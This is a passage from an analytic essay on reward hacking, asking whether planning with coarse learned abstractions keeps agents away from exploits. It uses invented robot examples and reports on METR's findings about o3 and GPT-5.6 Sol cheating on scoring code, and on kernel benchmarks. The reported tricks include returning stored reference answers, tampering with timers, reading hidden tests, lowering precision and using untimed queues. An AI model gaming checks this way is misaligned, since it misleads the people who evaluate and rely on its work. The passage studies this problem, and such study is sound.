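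*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that model exploitation remains a central concern and warns that a model's accuracy on standard prediction tests does not show how useful it will be for training a policy. Training may lead a policy towards the few situations that the model gets wrong, which a test averaged over many ordinary situations can miss.

The survey adds that some training methods are more vulnerable than others. A gradient-based method uses the model's internal structure to calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted reward. This is efficient, but it can also lead the policy straight to the model's errors. The delivery robot's controller, by contrast, found the bug only through random trial and error.

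Robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements face this problem when they train on predicted video. *HaWMPO* (2026) explains that the video model can hallucinate events that would not happen in reality, which can produce false rewards. The policy may then learn to exploit the model's biases instead of actions that work. *HaWMPO* cites an earlier system, WoVR, as evidence that such hallucinations can mislead training. Its own method gives less weight to segments where the model hallucinates badly.

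Training against a fixed model can work. Sommer and Schilling trained a planner entirely on imagined plans, using gradients through a fixed learned model. They limited its actions to a range based on recorded behaviour, so that the model would make predictions about familiar situations. In the two-room simulation, their planner succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the model and the version of the task. Navigating between two rooms is a simple problem, but the result shows that a planner can optimize hard against an imperfect model and still do well in the environment the model represents.

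## Whether training builds exploits into learned abstractions

The most serious objection to the optimistic argument is that training may shape an agent's abstraction to capture exploits, contrary to premise 4. The delivery robot's planner was given its eight routes, but many agents have to learn their coarse states and macro-actions, often from the proxy reward, which exploits increase. Training that favours useful distinctions should also favour distinguishing the drive along route B that scores 100 from ordinary drives along it, which score 8.

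### What an abstraction must keep to preserve value

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize their 2006 framework, which classifies state abstractions by what states must have in common to be merged. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task as a set of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The *optimal value* of an action is the total discounted reward an agent would collect by taking it and then acting as well as possible.

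| What merged states must share | Does planning over the coarse states give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each coarse state, for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The requirements are listed from strictest to loosest. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* explains that any abstraction meeting one requirement also meets all those below it.

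The agent has only the proxy reward, so "optimal" here means earning the most proxy reward. In the hallway with the software fault, suppose the exit gives 1 point and a reward loses 10 percent of its value with each step of delay. An agent that stays against the left wall in row ten collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which totals 10. An agent on the opposite side of the row earns nothing for its first three steps towards the wall, so its total is 7.29. None of the first four abstractions can therefore merge the whole row, although any of these abstractions could do so without the fault, because all five squares would then have the same value.

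The last type can, because the best action is "step left" in all five squares. But if the coarse model's weights describe an agent that rarely goes near the wall, averaging hides the points and the planner continues to the exit. The optimistic argument predicts this outcome, which occurs under the one type of abstraction that doesn't reliably preserve value.

Walsh and colleagues also show that an abstraction can safely drop some details that affect reward. In their example, one action changes the colour of the agent's current state, for a penalty that depends on the colour. Taking this action never helps, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore colour. A bug that made a bad action worse could likewise disappear from the abstraction, but an exploit that benefits the agent can't, because it changes the best action or its value.

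### When an exploit is too valuable to ignore

Most practical abstractions merge states that are similar rather than identical. Suppose an abstraction merges states only if their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove that for every detailed state $s$,

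$$V^*(s) - V_\phi(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward any policy can earn from $s$, $V_\phi(s)$ is the reward the agent earns from $s$ by following the coarse model's best policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for delayed reward.

The proof first shows that the coarse model's value for any action is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The planner might overrate the action it picks and underrate the best action, each by that much, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. The agent can repeat the mistake at every later step, so the discounted losses can add up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

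If every policy that avoids the exploit falls short of $V^*(s)$ by more than the bound, the planner's policy must sometimes use the exploit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the bound is 2. An agent in row ten can earn 10 by exploiting the fault but less than 1 by walking to the exit, so a planner with an abstraction this accurate can't just walk there.

However, the guarantee requires a very accurate abstraction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the bound on the loss is also 10, so the planner could lose everything. The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.005, even though total values can reach 100. Many useful abstractions are probably much less accurate than this, and the theorem does not establish whether they would hide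 an exploit.

The values also have to be accurate for the proxy reward. If they were computed from the true objective, the points from the fault would not count, and the abstraction could merge all five squares without losing accuracy. A designer would prefer that abstraction, but training uses only the proxy reward. The delivery robot's abstraction would improve, as measured by the proxy, if the exploit became one of its options.

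### Models that keep what affects reward

A *value-equivalent model* has to predict rewards and values correctly, but not the rest of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this in terms of one step of looking ahead. Let $v$ assign a value to every state. For a policy $\pi$, the one-step update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right],$$

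where $A$ is the action that the policy takes in state $s$, $r$ is the reward and $S'$ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them.

This leaves the model much freedom. Fully describing movement in a hallway with 100 squares and four actions takes 39,600 free numbers, because each of the 400 combinations of square and action needs 99 probabilities. Suppose the model must be value equivalent for every policy, but only for ten independent value functions. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, up to 36,000 numbers could remain free. Adding value functions reduces this freedom until only the true model is left.

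Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on small tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole. Using experience collected by a policy that acted at random, they trained one model to be value equivalent and another to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and they limited how complex each could be. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the first set of experiments their advantage was especially large under the tightest limits. When a model can't represent everything, training for value equivalence directs its limited capacity toward whatever affects reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as the ability to disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. But when a proxy reward defines the task, a bug that earns points is related to it.

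The best-known example of this approach is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected parts. The first turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates how promising each action is and how much reward will follow. A search uses all three to compare possible futures.

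Training replays stretches of the agent's recorded games. It adjusts all three parts together so that, over five imagined steps, their predictions match the rewards the agent received and the better estimates from search. The hidden state doesn't have to match the game's real state or contain enough information to redraw the screen. If a bug earned points in the recorded games, a model whose hidden state merged it with ordinary play would predict those points wrongly, and training would push the model to represent the two situations differently.

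Other agents learn by *reconstruction*: they compress each observation so that a network can rebuild the original from the compressed version. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, points out that this does not separate features that matter for control from features that don't. A background texture may be useless for choosing actions but essential for rebuilding the image. DreamerV3, an agent that relies on reconstruction, also sometimes fails to perceive things that are crucial to its task when there are visual distractions, according to Burchi and Timofte's *MuDreamer* (2024). Their agent instead learns by predicting values and its previous actions, and it coped better when they replaced the background with unrelated videos.

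Training on reconstruction alone could therefore satisfy premise 4 by leaving a barely visible exploit, such as two simulated legs overlapping by a few pixels, out of the compressed state. But the review also describes training the compressed state to predict reward, which would favor keeping information about the overlap.

### Training has to encounter the exploit

The theory requires checking whether two states have the same optimal values, but an agent may not know those values, which already include the exploit's reward. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact abstractions often requires solving the task first, which defeats the purpose of abstraction. Walsh and colleagues' method also starts by solving several example tasks, but it does so to save effort on later ones.

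An abstraction can instead merge states with similar rewards and transitions, which doesn't require solving the task first. For the 100-square hallway with $\gamma = 0.9$, this makes Abel and colleagues' bound about 900 times weaker for the same $\varepsilon$. Merging states this way still requires knowing what happens against the wall in row ten.

Value-equivalent training has the same limitation. Grimm and colleagues' definition requires correct updates in every state, but the agent can normally check them only against a sample of recorded transitions. If the agent never touched the wall in row ten, a model that merges the whole row can fit the sample perfectly.

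MuZero provides some evidence that this matters in practice. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that MuZero's model struggles to evaluate policies unlike those it has seen, which limits how much planning can improve MuZero's policy. MuZero partly compensates by steering its search towards actions that its trained policy already favours, where the model is more accurate. A bug that training never triggered would therefore be hard to exploit by planning, because the model would probably predict its reward wrongly and the search would seldom consider the actions that trigger it. The search might still pursue a reward that the model falsely predicts, as the Doom controller did when it prevented fireballs from forming, but nothing in particular would lead it to the real bug.

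According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), a representation trained only to predict rewards or past values can collapse if the agent receives zero reward for a long time. The network then has nothing to predict that would require it to tell situations apart. If a bug then supplied the agent's first reward, the details needed to recognize the bug might be among the first that the network learned.

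### Ten million practice drives

In an invented version of the delivery robot example, training almost certainly encounters the exploit. The robot drives route B at random ten million times before its planner starts work, so it should trigger the one-in-a-million bug about ten times. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 22,000. A program saves the wheel movements from the first drive that scores more than 50 and adds them to the planner's list as a ninth macro-action.

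The planner can now find the exploit by trying each of its nine options, because the search already happened during the practice drives. If each simulated drive took a second, ten million would take about 116 days on one computer or less than three hours on a thousand. The robot needs this practice only once and can then use the exploit on every later trip.

The exploit no longer lies below the planner's level of abstraction, because a trip that uses it now has a different coarse description from an ordinary trip along route B. The planner still doesn't represent the bug itself, only an option that scores 100.

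The exploit enters the abstraction because the program saves individual drives with unusually high scores. A program that recorded only route B's average score would give the planner no reason to choose that route, because ten lucky drives in ten million barely change the average. A program that saved a typical drive for each route would almost certainly leave out the exploit too.

The saved drive doesn't have to work every time. If the simulator had some randomness, the planner would still prefer it to the honest route if it triggered the bug on more than about one trip in 46.

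MuZero shows that real agents can rely on earlier search in a similar way. On Atari games, it played well even when it chose actions directly from its trained policy, without comparing possible futures. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero also learned an effective policy with only six simulated futures per move, fewer than the number of available actions. Limiting an agent's search when it acts therefore doesn't limit the influence of searches done during training.

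### A photograph hidden in a plain map

CycleGAN, the image-translation system that hid information in ordinary-looking maps, is the clearest example of training putting fine detail into a description that looks coarse. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs, using about 1,000 images of each kind. Training rewarded the networks for producing realistic images and for recovering the original image after converting it to the other kind and back.

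An ordinary map can't contain enough information to recover the original photograph, because the same map fits many photographs with different roof colours or trees in different places. Yet the recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, the original had black dots on a white roof and the map showed the area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the recovered photograph.

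Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps and found faint variations in areas that looked blank. To test whether these variations carried the missing information, they altered the maps slightly. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to change the recovered photograph almost as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother changes had much less effect. Most of the information was therefore in faint, fine-grained variations rather than in the roads and buildings that a person would see.

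In another test, they added a tree to a photograph in each of two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees. That network also became more sensitive to small changes as training continued, so both networks had adapted to the hidden signal.

This is good evidence that training can make a learned description carry details that its designers expected it to leave out. The map looked coarse to people, but the network could use details in it that they didn't see. It is weaker evidence about rare exploits, because every training image gave the networks feedback on how well they had recovered the original, so they could improve the hidden signal gradually. The delivery robot gets no feedback about its bug until it happens to make exactly the right movements.

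It also suggests how researchers could check whether an agent has learned a feature specific to an exploit. They could find pairs of situations that look the same in the intended coarse description, only one of which leads to the exploit, and compare the agent's internal states. It would be stronger evidence than a difference alone if a small change to one of those states also changed whether the agent used the exploit. Behaviour alone can't show whether the agent has such a feature. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, might have learned a distinct feature for standing on a box, or they might have surfed using the same features they used for ordinary movement.

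### Macro-actions learned from reward

Go-Explore's memory resembles the robot's ninth macro-action, because it kept the sequences that used the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge. But it saved them as ways to reach particular cells, not as behaviours a planner could use elsewhere. To learn reusable behaviours, an agent needs a way to discover options.

Hand-written options leave out unusual behaviour, both good and bad. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill may fail if a door is stuck and needs an odd combination of pushing and jiggling, while an agent with finer control could learn the right movements. Pushing the ramp through a wall in hide-and-seek required the same kind of precision, because it worked only at the right angle. An agent that learns its options from reward might acquire both skills, because it can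 be rewarded for exploiting a bug just as it can for opening a door.

Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017, learns options in this way. It adjusts what each option does and when it ends to increase the expected reward. But its options often shrink to about a step each, or the agent ends up using a single option for the whole task. An agent trained only on reward has little reason to commit to a long option, because it can do at least as well by reconsidering at every step. As Klissarov and colleagues note, single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy.

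If an agent's options shrink to single steps, it no longer has a coarse description of its actions that an exploit could lie below. Researchers can discourage this by penalizing the agent for each switch between options, but if an exploit requires only one precisely timed switch, a small penalty won't outweigh a gain of 92 points.

Training can also replace familiar human patterns with new ones. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, one of the researchers behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, recalls that over 40 days of playing against itself, the program gradually discovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then abandoned some of them for its own. Professional players now study these new sequences. They were better Go, not exploits, and AlphaGo Zero didn't store them as explicit options. Still, when reward determines which macro-actions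 survive, a designer can't count on them to resemble the sensible behaviours people would choose.

### How rare an exploit has to be

Defenders of coarse planning can reply that many exploits are too rare to occur during training. If an exploit happens by chance with probability $p$ on each attempt, an agent needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The robot would need about three million drives for the same chance of finding the one-in-a-million bug. If the bug occurred on one drive in a billion, ten million drives would give only a 1 percent chance of triggering it.

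Modern training can involve so many attempts that an agent encounters even very rare bugs. MuZero's main Atari results used 20 billion frames, or about five billion choices, since each action lasted four frames. A bug triggered by one choice in a million would occur about 5,000 times, and a one-in-a-billion bug about five times. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a version that learned more from each recorded game and used only 200 million frames. That version would encounter the one-in-a-million bug about 50 times and would probably never encounter the one-in-a-billion bug. Learning from less experience might therefore reduce an agent's exposure to rare exploits, although this version also had a lower median score.

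These figures assume that the chance of triggering the bug stays the same, but agents don't keep acting at random. If an exploit required 20 exact choices in a row from Atari's 18 actions, random play would produce it only about once in 10<sup>25</sup> attempts. Box surfing also required a long chain of actions, but the seekers had already learned to use ramps before they discovered it. When the parts of an exploit are useful on their own, training can assemble them before the whole exploit has earned any reward.

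Training can also make an exploit less likely. A robot that settles on the intended route before triggering the bug by chance might never trigger it, unless something later encourages it to explore.

### Competition for limited capacity

An agent's network might not have room to represent an exploit even after the agent encounters it. In another invented version of the robot example, a network predicts the score of each drive along route B but has room for only one distinction. It could learn to recognize either the one-in-a-million bug, which adds 92 points, or drives that clip the kerb, which make up half of all drives and score 0.2 points less than the rest.

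Training commonly reduces the average squared error of such predictions. Ignoring the bug adds about $0.000001 \times 92^2 = 0.0085$ to this error. Ignoring the kerb adds 0.01, because the network's prediction is off by 0.1 on every drive. The network would therefore learn to recognize the kerb and ignore a bug worth 460 times as much whenever it occurs. Because frequency matters this much, limited capacity offers some protection from rare exploits.

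However, if the bug occurred on one drive in a thousand, ignoring it would add about 8.5 to the error, far more than the kerb's 0.01. An agent that starts seeking out an exploit makes it more common in its training data, so the protection can disappear when it is most needed. The numbers also depend on how training measures error. MuZero used a measure other than squared error for Atari rewards because squared error was less stable when rewards varied greatly in size.

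Training on many tasks should reduce the influence of an exploit that exists in only one. If the robot's network learned from a hundred delivery tasks and one simulator had the bug, ignoring the bug would add only a hundredth as much to the average error as it would if the network trained on that simulator alone. But Walsh and colleagues' method for combining abstractions keeps a feature if it matters in any of the example tasks. This rule preserves legitimate features that only a few tasks need, but it would also keep a feature that identifies a bug, even if only one simulator had that bug.

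A bug can also be useful across tasks. Simulated robots that walk, run or carry things may all use the same physics engine, and a bug that lets them slide by hooking their legs together could help with each task that rewards movement. Favoring widely useful features filters out quirks specific to one task, but it could strengthen an exploit that the tasks share.

### Abstractions that form before any reward

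Premise 4 is most plausible when the abstraction is learned through prediction or imitation, with no influence from reward. Abel's dissertation describes work by Cobo and colleagues that groups states by what a human demonstrator would do in them. If the demonstrators always walk down the middle of the hallway, knowing whether a square touches the left wall in row ten does not help predict their behaviour, so the abstraction can drop that detail no matter how many points the fault would give.

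This depends on what the recordings contain. Players know about the treasure room curse, for example, and an abstraction learned from people who use it might include it as an ordinary skill. Some methods that Klissarov and colleagues survey also build options around bottlenecks, such as doorways. Such a method could treat a bug that let an agent pass through a wall as another doorway, so the resulting options might include the bug even if reward had no role in choosing them.

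Large language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they generate a sequence one token at a time, predicting each token from those before it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that this makes ordinary reinforcement learning inefficient, because the model explores only by varying individual tokens. The paper proposes *internal RL*, which instead reinforces a controller inside the model that takes longer, internally represented actions. It reports that internal RL can learn from rare rewards in cases where ordinary reinforcement learning fails.

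Longer actions leave an agent fewer sequences to search. A task with 50 steps and four possible actions at each step has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences. If the agent instead makes five choices among four macro-actions that last ten steps each, there are only 1,024. If one of these triggers a bug, random search will find it in about a thousand attempts on average. But if the bug requires a sequence that the macro-actions can't produce, the agent can't find it by choosing among them.

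Abstractions that form before any reward can therefore make some exploits easier to find while keeping others out of reach. If training on the reward then adjusts only the controller's choice among existing macro-actions, the agent still cannot reach an exploit that none of them contains. If it also adjusts the macro-actions themselves, any exploit the agent finds by chance can become part of them.

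## Agents that choose their level of detail, including language models

In the examples so far, something other than the planner set its level of detail. A designer listed the delivery robot's eight routes, or a program added a ninth after many practice drives. People often choose their own level of detail. A driver may think of a journey as three roads until a tyre sounds wrong, and then think about the tyre. Premise 5 of the optimistic argument is that the agent does not refine its abstraction in this way when doing so would benefit it.

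In *resource-rational* theories, an agent chooses its level of detail by weighing how much a more detailed picture of the task would improve its decisions against the effort of using it. If an exploit would raise the score, such an agent has a reason to look for one.

### How people decide which details matter

Mark Ho and colleagues formalized this trade-off in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They imagine someone pulling a coffee table across a living room. The person's mental picture of the room can include or omit each of two facts: pulling the table moves it, and backing into the couch makes the person stumble. Someone who leaves out the couch can still make a plan, but will trip while carrying it out.

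Let $c$ be the set of details in the picture, $\pi_c$ the best plan according to that picture, and $U(\pi_c)$ how well the plan works in the real task. The *value of representation* is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $|c|$ is the number of details. The first term depends on what happens in the real room, not on what the simplified picture predicts.

Ho and colleagues tested this model by asking people to move a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. The model subtracts 1 for each step taken and 1 for each obstacle included in the picture, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than one step. The model plans with each of the 128 possible sets of obstacles, tries each plan in the real maze, and favours the sets with the highest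 value. This gives a probability that a person's picture will include a particular obstacle.

The first experiment used 12 mazes and 161 people's ratings of how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues sorted the 84 obstacles by whether the model's probability was above one half and again by whether the average awareness was above one half. The correlation between the two classifications was about 0.52, so the model predicted much, but far from all, of what people noticed.

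People might also notice an obstacle just because they pass it. To test this, the researchers designed four mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. The obstacles vanished at the first move, so participants had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 of them saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one they thought had been real. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the answers of two other groups. One group had looked at the same patterns during an unrelated task, and the other had followed a trail of breadcrumbs through the maze without needing to plan.

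If an AI system chose its details in this way, $U$ would be the proxy reward. Knowing which wheel movements trigger the simulator bug would raise the delivery robot's score from 10 to 100, so this detail would be worth including unless the effort required outweighed the 90-point gain.

However, the model's calculation is not a realistic way to discover exploits. It plans with every subset of the seven obstacles and tests each plan in the true maze, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues stress that they are not describing how people choose which details to include. To do the same calculation for a simulator, an agent would already have to know about the bug.

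Most of the experiments also showed people the whole maze at the start. One version came closer to real inspection by hiding each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it. The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them. But people could still see the start and the goal, which suggested where an obstacle would matter, while a one-in-a-million bug gives no such clue.

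Ho and colleagues also describe a more flexible model, in which the agent can change its picture of the task at every step and is penalized only for the details it adds. The agent can plan coarsely at first and add detail when it reaches a part of the task that needs it, which premise 5 rules out.

### When a closer look pays

An agent that doesn't know whether an exploit exists has to decide whether to find out. Let $p$ be its estimate of the chance that a closer look will reveal a usable exploit, $G$ the gain in proxy reward over its best current plan, and $C$ the cost of looking. The agent should look when

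$$pG > C.$$

In the invented delivery robot example, $G$ is 90. If the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that inspecting the simulator will reveal the bug, the inspection is worth 0.9 points on average. The robot should inspect the simulator if the effort is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, but not if it is equivalent to losing 5.

A high cost may not protect for long, because the robot can save the movements as a macro-action and gain 90 points on every later trip. Even at a cost of 5, looking pays if the robot expects to make at least six trips. (Myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate results, could remove this incentive.)

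The estimate of $p$ can also change suddenly. Suppose it starts at one in a thousand, so looking is worth only 0.09 points. The controller then triggers the bug by accident, and the surprising score raises the estimate to one half. Looking is now worth 45 points, so the robot should inspect the simulator at either cost.

An agent gains less from an exploit when it can do well without it. If the honest route scored 60 instead of 10, the exploit would add only 40 points, and a 1 percent chance of finding it would not justify giving up 0.5 points. Agents therefore have the most to gain from exploits on tasks they can't otherwise do.

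The Minecraft agent that collected phantom crafting tables first imitated human players and then learned from reward. Dharna and colleagues report that another version, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not learn the trick. People reliably make real tables and simple tools in those minutes. More skill at the intended task removed the reason to exploit the bug, because an agent that can already make these items would lose later rewards by settling for a table it can't use.

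Sometimes an agent has an unrelated reason to spend effort examining the details. A programmer who opens a test file to find out why a program fails will see how the test works, whether or not they meant to game it. Once they have seen a loophole, they only have to decide whether to use it. The rule also assumes that the agent wants the proxy reward, not just the delivered parcel.

### Exploits that fit in a sentence

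A *language-model agent* is a language model that can repeatedly use tools, for example to read a file, run a program or search the web. It writes down what it intends to do, uses a tool, and decides what to do next based on the result. Its plan may be as coarse as "find out why the program is slow, rewrite the slow part and run the tests". But the same model also writes every character of the new code, so it is both the coarse planner and the low-level controller. It can move from one level to the other by opening a file, which usually takes little compute.

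Many exploits in software are also easy to describe coarsely. "Change the test" is as short a plan as "fix the program", and a model trained on text about programming has learned that people can edit tests. The agent still needs details to carry out the plan, such as which file to edit and what result the scoring program checks for, but it can look these up after it has had the idea. The hide-and-seek agents' trick with the ramp was different, because ordinary knowledge about ramps doesn't suggest that one will pass through a wall if pushed at the right angle.

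"Rewrote the slow part" and "changed the test" are different coarse descriptions, so only the steps for carrying out this exploit lie below the agent's level of abstraction, not the exploit itself.

Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that using *foundation models* (large models trained on broad collections of data) moves exploitation from the low-level quirks of a particular environment to high-level descriptions and social conventions.

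In ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began writing in comments that its code required advanced skills, and the second model copied these claims into its labels. The archive soon looked diverse, although much of the code was simple and unrelated to the labels. The exploit amounts to "say that the puzzle is harder than it is". It stopped working when the researchers showed the second model only the code.

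Training can also teach a language model a coarse exploit without any planning. A team at OpenAI trained a model too strongly on a reward for positive sentiment, and the model learned to turn every story into a wedding party. A coarse planner could easily represent this exploit as "end with a wedding".

Some exploits involving language depend on exact wording. Rainbow Teaming, an automated safety test, searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. It repeatedly altered prompts, used a second model to score the responses, and saved the prompts with high scores. Some of the resulting prompts were so unusual that the scoring model misclassified safe responses as unsafe. The search found these prompts by selection, which required no explanation of why the wording worked.

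### What o3 did when it could see the scoring code

In 2025, METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, published some of the first measurements of how often language-model agents behave this way. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* focuses on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software compared the program's output with an answer that it had already calculated. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program found the stored answer and returned it. It also stopped the software from measuring the running time properly, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast. A comment in the code gives the plan in ordinary language: "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it". (A tensor is an array of numbers.)

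o3 needed precise knowledge of the scoring software to find the stored answer, but not to think of looking for it. It could also tell the exploit apart from the intended solution. When METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. The agent playing Coast Runners had no concept of a race that it was failing to finish, whereas o3's description of the task included both the exploit and the fact that the user did not want it.

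METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked at some point in every run.

A possible explanation is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. This would fit the inspection rule, since inspecting visible code takes almost no effort. METR suggests that seeing the function may also have led the model to consider bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder than the HCAST tasks, and the agent used different supporting software on each. METR also searched for exploits differently. On RE-Bench, it examined unusually high scores and then checked every run in the affected groups of tasks, while on HCAST it used another language model to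 flag suspicious runs. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of visible scoring code.

METR also tested whether instructions would help. It added one of four messages to the prompt for a single task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to game the score. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When the message said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to game the score in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR cautions that the story was obviously contrived. Because METR counted plans in the first response, these exploits were part of the model's initial outline of the work rather than the result of a long investigation.

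In another task, which was to build a system for solving programming problems, o3 often looked for an exploit that wasn't there. It wrongly assumed that the answers were in the files and wrote code to read them. An agent would do this if it had learned that such answers are often available, because its estimate of $p$ would then be high even when the true chance was zero.

METR's tests give the model no reward for its score, so o3 could not have learned these habits from them. METR believes that o3 learned them during training, where similar exploits would have earned reward, and then applied them to new tasks, though METR could not observe the training directly. If so, o3 brought the general habit from training and worked out the details of each exploit by inspecting the task, which would undermine premises 4 and 5 together.

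The people who tried METR's tasks could also read the files and earned money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who used this kind of exploit. The effort of reading the files can't explain the difference between people and models. People may have expected to get caught or considered it cheating, and METR notes that they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### One model, three estimates

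A year later, exploits were affecting METR's main measure of ability, the *50 percent time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

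METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
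|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure probably reflects the tests more than the model's ability to do long projects. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

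When METR excluded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have involved cheating. The inspection rule would predict this if the model had little chance of completing the tasks honestly, because the gain from an exploit would then be large. But long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to find an exploit, and METR did not try to separate the two explanations.

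In both examples that METR describes, the model searched for hidden information. In one, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A plan such as "find out what the hidden tests check" is coarse, but the model could not know what the tests contained until it looked. Those details were below the level of its initial description of the task, and it refined that description when doing so would raise its score.

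### Programs that only look fast

Code for graphics chips provides better counts of individual exploits. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two large arrays of numbers. A typical benchmark checks the kernel's output against a reference, allowing for small numerical errors, and measures how long the kernel takes. Because the benchmark treats a kernel as little more than an output and a time, an agent can exploit anything those two measurements miss.

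*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5 percent of the total.

| Exploit | Share of all submissions | The idea in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 6.4% | Calculate less exactly |
| Altered timing functions | 3.3% | Report a shorter time |
| Work outside the timed queue | 2.5% | Work where the clock isn't running |
| Reused outputs | 1.6% | Return an answer saved earlier |
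| Others | 0.7% | Various |

All four main ideas are simple enough for a coarse plan, though each needs technical knowledge to carry out. The most common one exploits the check's tolerance for numerical error. An agent does the calculation with 16-bit numbers, accurate to about three decimal digits, instead of 32-bit numbers, accurate to about seven, and then converts the result back. The output is slightly wrong but still passes the check.

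Engineers often reduce precision to save time, so it can be hard to say whether this is an exploit. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) points out that whether a numerical deviation is acceptable depends on the calculations that follow. A test of the kernel alone can't show whether it is, because the test treats every output within the tolerance as equally good. The benchmark instead runs each kernel inside a complete AI system, where reused or outdated results soon produce detectable errors.

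Training a model to write fast kernels can also teach it exploits. During the early training of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model learned to put work on extra queues that the KernelBench benchmark did not time. It also learned to save results and return them when the same input addresses appeared again, to delay calculations until after the measurement, and to make a program look faster by reducing certain parameters. Rewarding measured speed would reinforce each trick, even if the model first produced it by chance.

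*SOL-ExecBench* rejected submissions that used two of the same tricks, untimed queues and reused outputs. An agent could have thought of these tricks while working on the task, remembered them from public code or learned them in training. The finished kernel looks the same in each case, so these counts can't show how often agents inspect the scoring software rather than repeat what they already learned.

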